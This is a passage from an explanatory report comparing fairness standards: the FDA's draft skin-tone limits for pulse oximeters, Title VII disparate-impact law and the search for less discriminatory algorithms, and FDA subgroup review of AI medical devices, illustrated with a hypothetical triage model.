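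The parents reply in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that under this baseline a school board could set a racial target, hit it, and never have to explain its motives. They also argue that the Constitution protects individuals, not groups. An appeals court in New York took a similar view in 2024. It let a claim proceed even though the number of Asian American students admitted had risen in some years, because the policy could still have excluded some of them over their race.

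Both baselines have statistical problems too. At Takoma Park, the Asian American share of the applicant pool also fell that year, from 16.1% to 13.2%. If the Asian American share of admitted students had fallen in proportion, it would have been about 29%, so the before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the new procedure. The applicant pool contains every fifth-grader, whatever their scores. Comparing admissions with it is therefore a comparison of selection rates, which can't show whether strong students from one group are turned away more often than equally strong students from another. The parents' data are closer to that question. They calculated that a child from one of the lowest-poverty schools needed a maths score at the district's 93rd percentile to enter the lottery for the science programs, while a child from one of the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th.

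The Court will decide only whether the parents must show an effect relative to the applicant pool. The last main brief is due in January 2027. The ruling will be about intentional discrimination by a government body, so it won't establish where an AI developer should set a limit.

However, replacing the current triage model with Y raises the same dispute. Group A's error rate would rise from 1.5% to 2%, though it would still be half of group B's. The schools have a fixed number of places, so admitting one child means turning away another, but a triage model can often improve for one group without getting worse for the other. The developer should have to look for such a version before asking group A to accept Y. A version that missed 1.5% in group A and 4% in group B would pass every rule in the table except the ratio of error rates.

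## Pulse oximeters: a numerical limit on the difference between groups

Pulse oximeters are fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen. Many of them read higher on dark skin than on light skin, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. In January 2025, the FDA proposed numerical limits on how much the devices' errors may differ between groups.

### How pigment changes a reading

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, that is loaded with oxygen. Measuring it exactly takes a blood sample from an artery. A pulse oximeter instead shines two kinds of light through the finger, typically red at 660 nanometres and infrared at 940, as FDA slides explain. Blood low in oxygen absorbs more red light and less infrared, so the device can calculate saturation from the ratio between the two. It uses only the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat,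 to exclude everything in the finger except arterial blood.

Pigment doesn't completely cancel out, even though skin doesn't pulse. One explanation is that melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths of the red light more strongly, so the light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs less of this light, so it looks richer in oxygen than it is. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, fits this explanation, because a laser's light has practically a single wavelength, but it had only 18 participants in its light and dark groups. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* calls for more research on the size of the effect and on how it interacts with other problems, such as weak blood flow.

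According to the BMJ Group, a normal pulse oximeter reading is 95% to 100%, and a reading below about 90–92% generally calls for medical attention. A patient with a true saturation of 87% and a reading of 93% may therefore get oxygen late or not at all. In 2022, an FDA advisory panel concluded that the devices' uneven performance put patients with dark skin at greater risk from their illnesses.

### A small bias and many missed cases

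During the pandemic, England's National Health Service gave covid patients oximeters to use at home. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these oximeter models on 903 intensive-care patients. The study compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples taken at the same time, and measured skin colour with an instrument.

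At the same true saturation, the five oximeter models read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. The health service had told patients to seek help if their reading was 94% or lower, and the researchers counted how often a reading was above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or less. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The same model had the highest rate in both groups.

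An invented example shows how a small bias can have such a large effect. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the device's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the threshold for acting is 94%. With no bias, the reading is above 94% about 7% of the time. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high on average, this rises to about 23%.

False alarms were less common for patients with dark skin. All five models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so at high saturations the readings could be more accurate for dark skin. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Their patients were critically ill, and poor blood flow in the fingers may have made the effect larger than it would be in people using oximeters at home.

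In a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, described by the American College of Cardiology (2025), readings that were too high, the dangerous kind of error, were more common in patients with dark skin. The average error was misleading because it was smaller for Black patients. According to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, readings were on average 2.4 points too low for White patients and 1.5 points too low for Black patients.

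Error rates also vary by brand. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* cites an experiment by Gudelunas and colleagues on healthy volunteers. A Masimo device missed low oxygen in 30.2% of readings from volunteers with dark skin and weak blood flow, compared with 7.9% for a Nellcor device. However, a study of a Masimo device in 50 hospital patients, reported by Medical Economics (2025), found no meaningful difference by skin colour. Nearly 40% of its samples came from patients with weak blood flow, but 50 patients is a small sample for ruling out a difference.

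A 2024 systematic review, also led by Daniel Martin, supports the general finding that oximeters overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. The size of the bias was hard to establish because many earlier studies used ethnicity as a stand-in for skin colour. Two of the largest studies that followed patients directly had conflicting results. One, with 394 intensive-care patients, found more bias in darker skin, while the other, with 400 hospital patients, found no effect. Both judged skin colour subjectively.

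### The old pass mark

For years, the main test of an oximeter was a single number called Arms, the root mean square error:

Arms = √[average of (reading − true saturation)²]

The FDA's 2013 guidance set the limit on Arms, the root-mean-square error of the readings, at 3%, and the 2017 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set it at 4%. Arms combines bias with random error, and random error is usually the larger of the two. In the invented example, a bias of 1.5 points raises Arms only from 2.0% to 2.5% but more than triples the number of missed cases. Martin and colleagues also found that Arms was insensitive to bias in their data, where it showed no consistent pattern by skin colour.

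The 2013 guidance called for at least two participants with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, according to *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors*. But a typical test had about ten participants, according to *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a Lancet Global Health commission, so it could have as few as two with dark skin. The guidance also didn't define "dark".

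Suppose a device has no bias for eight people with light skin but reads 5 points too high, on average, for two people with dark skin. If the random error is again 2 points for everyone, the average squared error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (25 + 4) = 9, so Arms is exactly 3% and the device passes. Comparing the two groups directly would not have helped much, because two unusual people can create or hide a difference.

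It's also unclear how many manufacturers followed the recommendation. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. A manufacturer could have tested a diverse group without mentioning it in the summary, but a buyer would have no way of knowing.

### What the 2025 draft requires

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends testing a device on at least 150 healthy adults in a laboratory. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls to about 70%, while testers compare the device's readings with blood samples. The testers should make at least 3,000 such comparisons.

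Testers classify each volunteer's forehead on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colours from light to dark. At least a quarter of the volunteers must fall into each of three groups, tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. The testers also use an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan[(L* − 50)/b*]

L* is the skin's lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is its yellowness. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light, and skin with an L* of 35 and a b* of 12 has an angle of −51°, which counts as dark. At least half of the darkest group must have an angle of −50° or lower, so a manufacturer can't fill the group with people who only just qualify. Measuring skin colour with an instrument is useful because people misjudge it by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that a different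 visual scale often classified volunteers as dark when the instrument did not.

A device has to meet all of these limits:

| What the limit applies to | True saturation 70–85% | Above 85%, up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in average error between any two Monk groups | Under 3.5 points | Under 1.5 points |
| Difference in average error across 100° of skin-colour angle, measured where the sensor sits | Under 3.5 points | Under 1.5 points |
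| Arms for all volunteers together | Under 3% over the whole range | Under 3% over the whole range |

The whole 95% confidence interval, not just the measured value, must be within each limit, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The draft also recommends enrolling suitable volunteers in the order they become available and keeping all of them in the analysis, even those with missing data. Both make it harder to choose a favourable sample.

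Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit may be too loose. The largest bias in their study was about that size, and biases up to that size came with far more missed cases in patients with dark skin. But the confidence requirement makes the limit stricter in practice, because a device whose true gap is 1.5 points would almost always fail.

Any limit on a gap, including this one, also allows a bias that all groups share. In the invented example, a device that read 1.5 points too high for every patient would have no gap and an Arms of 2.5%. It could meet every limit in the table and still miss 23% of cases like the one described. Catching that device would require a limit on missed cases in each group, at the reading where patients or doctors are supposed to act.

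### Thirty-four oximeters and four pass marks

For *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), researchers tested 34 common oximeters on healthy adults and applied two existing pass marks and two expected ones. The expected versions were based on what the FDA and ISO had shared when the researchers designed the study. With groups of 24 volunteers, the results were:

| Pass mark | Devices that passed, of 34 |
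|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017: Arms of 4% or less | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013: Arms of 3% or less | 22 |
| Expected ISO standard: limits on Arms and on the difference by skin colour | 21 |
| Expected FDA criteria | 1 |

Of the 34 devices, 33 failed the expected FDA criteria, but only 11 read higher for volunteers with dark fingers than for those with light ones across the full range of saturations. Failing the criteria therefore doesn't show that a device is biased against people with dark skin. At least 21 of the 22 devices that met the old 3% limit failed the expected criteria, so they must have failed for a reason other than that limit.

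Sample size probably explains much of this. Suppose a device has no bias, but its average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (also an invented figure). With six light-skinned and six dark-skinned volunteers, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 1.7 points, so the device would fail the 1.5-point limit even if the measured difference were zero. With 50 volunteers in each group, the margin falls to about 0.6 points, and the device would pass with any measured difference below 0.9. In the actual study, more devices passed when the groups were larger than 24.

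Whether a device passed also depended on which volunteers took part. When the researchers simulated different sets of volunteers, 18 of the 34 devices passed with some sets and failed with others. A manufacturer that is allowed to repeat the test can exploit this. If a device has a 30% chance of passing with any one set of volunteers, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A regulator therefore needs to know about every test the manufacturer ran, including the failures.

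In the 34-device study, 21 oximeters met the expected ISO criteria and one met the expected FDA criteria, though both sets of criteria limited the difference by skin colour. The results show that a limit, a confidence requirement and a sample size have to be chosen together. They are a poor basis for estimating how many oximeters would pass the FDA's test with 150 volunteers.

### Objections from manufacturers and doctors

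More than 50 organisations and companies commented on the draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called the figure of 150 volunteers arbitrary. They wanted the FDA to follow the new ISO standard, which was then expected to require 24. They also warned that testing laboratories couldn't handle such large studies, which might cause shortages, especially of devices for newborns.

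The manufacturers have a point that the sample size needs more justification. The draft says 150 volunteers should give a device at least an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, but it doesn't show the calculation. However, cutting the number to 24 while keeping the confidence requirement would hurt the manufacturers, because even unbiased devices would often fail.

AdvaMed's warning about home devices is harder to dismiss. Many oximeters in shops and online are sold for fitness or aviation, and these don't need FDA clearance as long as their makers make no medical claims. Most over-the-counter oximeters have no clearance, according to Undark (2025). If the test becomes more expensive, more companies may sell their devices this way, and patients may rely on devices that nobody has checked for bias.

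The draft recommends a prominent statement on devices that pass, but the American Medical Association wanted the FDA to also recommend warning labels on devices with a known bias. It argued that the draft doesn't ensure clear disclosure when a device performs badly for some patients. An article in Medical Brief objects that the draft relies too much on judging skin colour by eye and doesn't require tests on patients. Such tests are difficult because patients with stable low oxygen are rare in well-equipped hospitals, so the article suggests making laboratory tests more like clinical conditions instead. The San Francisco results support the concern about not testing on patients, since Arms was 3.9% in those critically ill patients, above the 3% limit for healthy volunteers.

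### New devices under a draft rule

The FDA's website still marked the guidance as a draft in April 2026. Even a final version would be only a recommendation, and a manufacturer could propose another way to meet the legal requirements. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers of oximeters already on the market to collect data on skin colour and submit it. The FDA would generally review new data within 30 days if the device hadn't changed significantly, and would publish a list of devices that had passed. The draft sets no deadline for withdrawing devices that fail.

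ISO finished first, publishing *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) in April. The standard requires more participants and a lower root-mean-square error (Arms) than the 2017 standard did, as well as a calculation of how much the error depends on skin pigment.

Manufacturers have started to advertise how their oximeters perform across skin colours. In June 2026, Medtronic announced FDA clearance for an oximeter with a new processor, designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. In January, it had said that the device's accuracy was better than the threshold in the FDA's draft. That is a weaker claim than meeting the limits on the difference between groups, because a device can have a low Arms and still be biased.

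HospiMedica's *Reusable Pulse Oximetry Sensor Improves Accuracy Across Skin Tones* (2026) reports that Philips's newly cleared finger sensor had an Arms of 1.6%, and that its accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at saturations of 85% to 100%. That difference is well within the draft's 1.5-point limit, if the two measures are comparable. But the numbers come from Philips's own tests, and the article gives no difference for saturations below 85%, where the draft allows a larger gap.

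The FDA cleared both devices after their manufacturers showed that each was substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. That older device may itself be biased, so clearance doesn't show whether either new device meets the draft's limits.

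## When a disparity is excused: justification and better alternatives

Under the FDA's draft, an oximeter with a 4-point gap between groups fails whatever the reason for the gap. US employment law, by contrast, sets no maximum gap. An employer whose hiring practice has an adverse impact must justify the practice, and even an employer that does so may lose if it refused a better alternative.

### The three steps of a claim

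Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991. The text, as printed in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes an adverse impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ...".
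3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less adverse impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose a warehouse screens applicants with a game that measures reaction time, and the game passes 60% of men and 40% of women. A woman who sues has to show that the game causes the gap. The company must then show that quick reactions matter for the work. If the company shows this, she could still win by showing that a trial shift would also identify good workers, with a smaller gap, and that the company won't use one.

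The first step prevents workers from relying only on the make-up of a workforce. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that most cannery workers were non-white and most people in the other jobs were white. The Supreme Court ruled that they had to name the specific practice responsible. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but allowed courts to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the worker can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A model that turns thousands of inputs into one score seems a natural candidate for this exception.

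In the same case, the Court had also made workers responsible for disproving the employer's justification. Congress reversed that part, so an employer without convincing evidence now loses at the second step. An employer also can't use business necessity to defend intentional discrimination. It couldn't, for example, justify giving a model each applicant's race by arguing that race helps predict performance.

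### What a validation study measures

Employers usually defend a test with a validation study, which checks whether the test measures something the job requires. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds. A criterion-related study checks whether people with higher scores do better work. A content study checks whether the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study checks whether the test measures a trait, such as leadership, that the job has been shown to need.

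In a criterion-related study, researchers analyse the job to decide what counts as good performance and choose a measure of it, such as output or supervisors' ratings. They then collect test scores and performance measures for the same people and calculate the correlation between them, which is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly. The guidelines generally require the correlation to be significant at the 5% level.

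A statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to be useful. Suppose test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. About 60% of the people in the top half on the test will be in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for a useless test. With 1,000 employees, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant, but the figure would be only 52%. The guidelines therefore call for evidence of a test's usefulness as well as its validity.

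Employers have performance data only for people they hired. If they hired those with the best test scores, the narrow range of scores makes the test look less predictive than it is. Supervisors may also rate one group unfairly, and a test that predicts their ratings will then look valid partly because it reproduces their bias.

Training a model on a company's employees doesn't validate the model. The pymetrics models learned to distinguish a client's current employees from other people, but a trait can be common among employees without making anyone better at the job. A validation study would have to show that the applicants the models recommended did better work than the rejected applicants would have done.

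A reviewer at a release gate could ask for similar evidence. For example, if a triage model rates badly spelled messages as less urgent, the developer should have to show that this helps it identify emergencies.

### How good the justification must be

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued to the EEOC on June 9, would make the second and third steps much easier for employers. The Office, which advises the executive branch, concluded that an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diploma requirements are job-related. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. A worker's proposed alternative would have to be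 equally effective, including in cost, and the employer would win if it were reasonably debatable whether the alternative met that standard.

The Office's best argument is that employers might find it cheaper to adjust the racial proportions of their hires to avoid claims than to defend their tests. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so nearly every employer could face a claim. Defending a test is expensive, and the Office counts 34 "essential" requirements in the guidelines just for documenting a criterion-related study. The government can't constitutionally order employers to adjust their hiring by race, and the Office argues that it can't pressure them into it either.

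To avoid this conflict, the Office treats adverse impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent. If an employer keeps a pointless requirement that excludes mostly one group, or refuses an alternative that would cost it nothing, the exclusion may have been deliberate. The Office thinks the inference of intent is too weak when the requirement has a plausible business purpose.

Several former EEOC officials, including past chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, as well as intentional discrimination. They say the Office relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also warn that the Office's standard would let employers use AI screening tools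 without checking them against the requirements of the job.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the argument about incentives. In their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they write that the Office has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and they deny that it requires racial proportionality. An employer can keep using a well-justified test despite a large gap, unless it refuses a suitable alternative.

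On the second step, the former officials have the stronger case. The statute's test is whether a practice is related to "the position in question", and an SAT requirement could be a rational way to choose employees in general without having much to do with warehouse work. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026) points out that Congress deliberately gave employers the burden of persuasion. Presuming that most requirements are job-related shifts much of that burden back to workers.

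The Office's list of presumptively valid requirements also includes both kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs and had introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

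The third step is less clear. The words "equally effective" aren't in the statute, and the Office inserts them in square brackets when it quotes the text. Congress instead told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office cites *Wards Cove* for its strict standard, but the passage it cites quotes a 1988 opinion, which predates the cut-off. Only four justices joined that part of the 1988 opinion. Later cases don't settle the matter, because the Court has described the alternative both as one that "serves the employer's legitimate needs" and as "equally valid".

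### Ricci and the problem of correcting results by race

Both of those phrases appear in the summary of the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case that best illustrates the Office's concern. In 2003, firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. The pass rates were:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
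| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The impact ratios were between 0.34 and 0.59, far below four-fifths. Under the city's rules, the top ten scorers were eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts, and all ten were White. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, others if it didn't. The city threw the results out, and White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted sued.

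The Court ruled for them five to four, holding that rejecting the results because of the race of the people who did well was itself intentional discrimination. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. A large gap isn't enough, because it proves only the first step of a worker's case.

New Haven had little evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that a better alternative existed. Its consultants had interviewed officers, ridden along with them on duty, and based the questions on material that the fire chiefs had approved. The city never asked for the technical report that the consultants' contract provided for. Its main proposed alternative was to change the weighting of the written and oral exams, then 60% and 40% of the score, which would have allowed it to consider Black candidates for the open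 posts. The 60/40 split came from a contract with the firefighters' union, but the city couldn't show that it was arbitrary or that another split would identify qualified officers equally well.

The case supports the Office's claim that fear of a lawsuit can push an employer into discriminating by race. But the firefighters won without any change to the standard for business necessity, so existing law could already punish that response. *The War Between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* explains that the Court left open the bigger question of whether avoiding liability for adverse impact can ever justify racial preferences under the Constitution.

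New Haven discarded its test results after it knew who had passed. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to make the test fair to people of every race. A developer who compares several models before releasing one is closer to an employer still designing its test than to New Haven. The Office is stricter, and regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that could make it illegal for an employer to choose one of two equally good hiring models because it is less discriminatory, even though the third step makes the employer liable for refusing to choose it.

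Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. The ban does not cover medical triage, but in hiring it rules out many of the corrections that fairness researchers use, including the Fairlearn tool that Narla tested. The developer of a hiring model therefore has to narrow a gap in another way, such as by changing the inputs, the training or what the model predicts, and then apply the same rule to everyone.

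### Where the law stands in December 2026

All three steps are still law, since the Office's opinion binds neither courts nor private parties. However, a 2025 executive order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). CBS News reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department also issued a rule effectively ending the theory's use against programs that receive federal money.

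The EEOC has been withdrawing its guidance too. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It had also published a plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*). The proposal went to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), but there was no public sign of a final rule by early December.

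Rescinding the guidelines could hurt employers as well as workers. According to the National Law Review, employers would still be liable for adverse impact but would lose the officially accepted method of justifying a test. Courts may still apply the guidelines' principles, and the EEOC says its decision wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Workers can still sue, and the best-known case about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected more than 100 of his applications. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claims of adverse impact proceed against Workday, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The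 judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The age claim falls under a separate statute, which the Office said its opinion doesn't cover because the Constitution doesn't treat age like race. But employers have an easier defence under that statute. They only need to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

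State laws are another reason for developers to keep testing. California, New York and Texas have their own rules on adverse impact, according to Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. New Jersey adopted detailed regulations on adverse impact in December 2025.

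The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* says that employers could raise the same constitutional objections against these laws, and that the president has told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them.

### Searching among models of equal accuracy

When Congress wrote the third step, finding an alternative usually meant designing and validating a new test. A machine learning developer can produce hundreds of alternatives by changing the training sample, the inputs, the settings or the random numbers used to start training. Many of these models will be about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people.

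In the triage example, version X misses 2% of emergencies overall, 1% in group A and 11% in group B. A model with rates of 1.5% and 6.5%, or 2% in both, would have the same average, so a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer any of the three. The developer can find out whether all three can be built only by searching for them.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies using predictive models for jobs, housing or credit should be legally required to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. Under the usual rules, the worker has to find one. But a rejected applicant rarely has the data or computing resources to retrain a vendor's model, whereas the vendor tries many versions anyway. A company may also avoid having to accept or refuse an alternative by never looking for one.

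One of the largest gains on record came from changing what a model predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick White patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%. Finding this alternative depended on someone noticing that cost was a poor measure of need, rather than on choosing between two models that predicted the same thing equally well.

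Disparities can also be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied public policy problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They found that equalising the share of people in need whom a model identified in each group reduced accuracy by almost nothing. But they used a separate cut-off for each group, which an employer could not do for race or sex.

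In two papers, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas have analysed the limits of searches for less discriminatory algorithms. On a fixed set of past cases, a developer can almost always find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, but the improvement may not carry over to new people. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions that all miss 11% of group B's emergencies, and tests each on 500 of those emergencies. The measured rates will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the luckiest version will appear to miss only about 7.5%. (Testing every version on the same messages would usually reduce the spread.) The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version again on new cases.

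Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding a model with less disparity at a given level of performance is computationally hard in the worst case, but they found that simple searches that need little computation often work well. A more practical problem is that an alternative can meet the business's needs and narrow the gap while leaving people worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. For example, a lender could equalise approval rates partly by making loans that the borrowers can't repay.

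A failed search doesn't usually prove that no better model exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method for lenders that use linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The method either finds a less discriminatory model that meets set performance limits or certifies that there isn't one. The certificate covers only linear models with the same inputs, so another kind of model might still do better.

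### Whether version Y is equally effective

Even a successful search for a better alternative may end in a dispute over a small loss of accuracy. Upstart, an online lender, had an outside law firm monitor the fairness of its lending model. By the final report in 2024, the company and the firm still could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up for a smaller disparity.

Version X of the triage model misses 2.0% of emergencies overall and version Y misses 2.2%, but Y reduces group B's miss rate from 11% to 4%. Under the Office's reading, Y isn't equally effective, because it misses 200 more emergencies in every 100,000. If Title VII applied to triage, a developer could keep X under this reading without breaking the law.

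If the alternative only has to serve the developer's legitimate needs, there is a good case for Y. The developer set the limit at 3% and has been using a version that misses 2.55%, so it would be odd to call 2.2% inadequate. The best reply is that a pass mark is only the minimum a developer will accept, and that 200 missed emergencies are a real loss. In hiring, a less accurate test mostly harms the employer, whereas here a less accurate model harms patients, particularly those in group A.

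The developer might not be able to measure the loss. If it ran both versions on the same messages, it would need about 31,000 emergencies for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2-point difference, even if the two versions disagreed as rarely as their error rates allow. About 220 emergencies from group B for each version would be enough to detect that group's improvement. A test of ordinary size would therefore show a large benefit to group B and no significant loss overall.

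That doesn't prove the two versions are equally accurate. As in equivalence testing, the developer could instead decide, before seeing any results, how much average accuracy it would give up for a large improvement in the worst-served group. With a margin of half a percentage point, Y would have an 80% chance of passing a test on about 11,000 emergencies, again in the most favourable case. With a margin of a tenth of a point, Y should fail however large the test is. Title VII doesn't set a margin, so the developer or its regulator would have to choose one and defend it to the patients in both groups.

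## Medical device review: evidence by subgroup and conditions on sale

The FDA has mostly avoided setting a margin for AI medical devices. Apart from special cases such as the draft oximeter limits, its reviewers ask for results by subgroup and decide case by case whether they are good enough. If a result is weak, they can restrict the device's sale or attach conditions to it instead of refusing it.

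The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft since January 2025, is the fullest account of the evidence the agency wants. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It was on the second-tier list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The final version will still contain only recommendations.

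### From intended use to test results

The manufacturer of a hypothetical device that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs would first write a statement of intended use, specifying what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it. This statement determines which patients the test must include. A device for all adults needs evidence from all kinds of adults, which is more than a device for one hospital department needs.

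The FDA then classifies the device by risk as class I (low), class II (moderate) or class III (high). Most AI devices are in class II, where manufacturers usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one, as with the oximeters. The older device need not contain any AI. If nothing comparable exists, the manufacturer can use a route called De Novo, in which the FDA also writes rules for later devices of the same type. Class III devices generally need full approval based on their own evidence.

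The choice of performance measure depends on who acts on the output. If the device works alone, its own detection rate matters most. If it assists a radiologist, the usual study compares radiologists' performance with and without it. The two measures can give different subgroup results, because a radiologist may catch the device's mistakes in one group and accept them in another.

Test data must be separate from training data, and the draft recommends keeping it from the developers. It should generally come from hospitals that didn't supply the training data, and three or more in different parts of the US may be appropriate. One reason is that patients from one group often go to the same few hospitals, so a model can learn to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the disease. A test at the same hospital wouldn't reveal this.

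Suppose the manufacturer has promised to show that the device catches more than 85% of collapsed lungs. The results are:

| X-rays from | Collapsed lungs | Caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanners | 560 | 522 | 93% | 91–95% |
| Mobile scanners | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60–86% |
| All scanners | 600 | 552 | 92% | 90–94% |

The FDA generally does not accept a main result that ignores statistical uncertainty. The device meets its target because the whole interval for all scanners combined is above 85%. But it may be missing a quarter of the cases on mobile scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

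The draft asks for a breakdown by subgroup, which should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital, equipment (including the brand of camera), and disease variables such as severity. Where relevant, it should also cover the user's skill. This list is broader than the one used in employment law, and it is consistent with evidence that technical conditions can matter as much as demographics. If demographic data are missing, the draft says the manufacturer should explain why and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

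However, the draft sets no general limit on the gap between groups. It requires a test large enough to reach a firm conclusion about a group only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise it calls only for "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup". The manufacturer therefore has to prove that the device works overall, but a weak result in a small group can remain inconclusive. In the table, the interval for mobile scanners just includes 85%, so the manufacturer could say that the test had not shown a failure.

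### Cases that a device declines to read

A device can also appear more accurate if it rejects difficult images. The FDA's draft describes two skin disease detectors that use the same diagnostic model, one of which discards more images as low quality. The stricter device will probably score higher, although it leaves more patients without a result.

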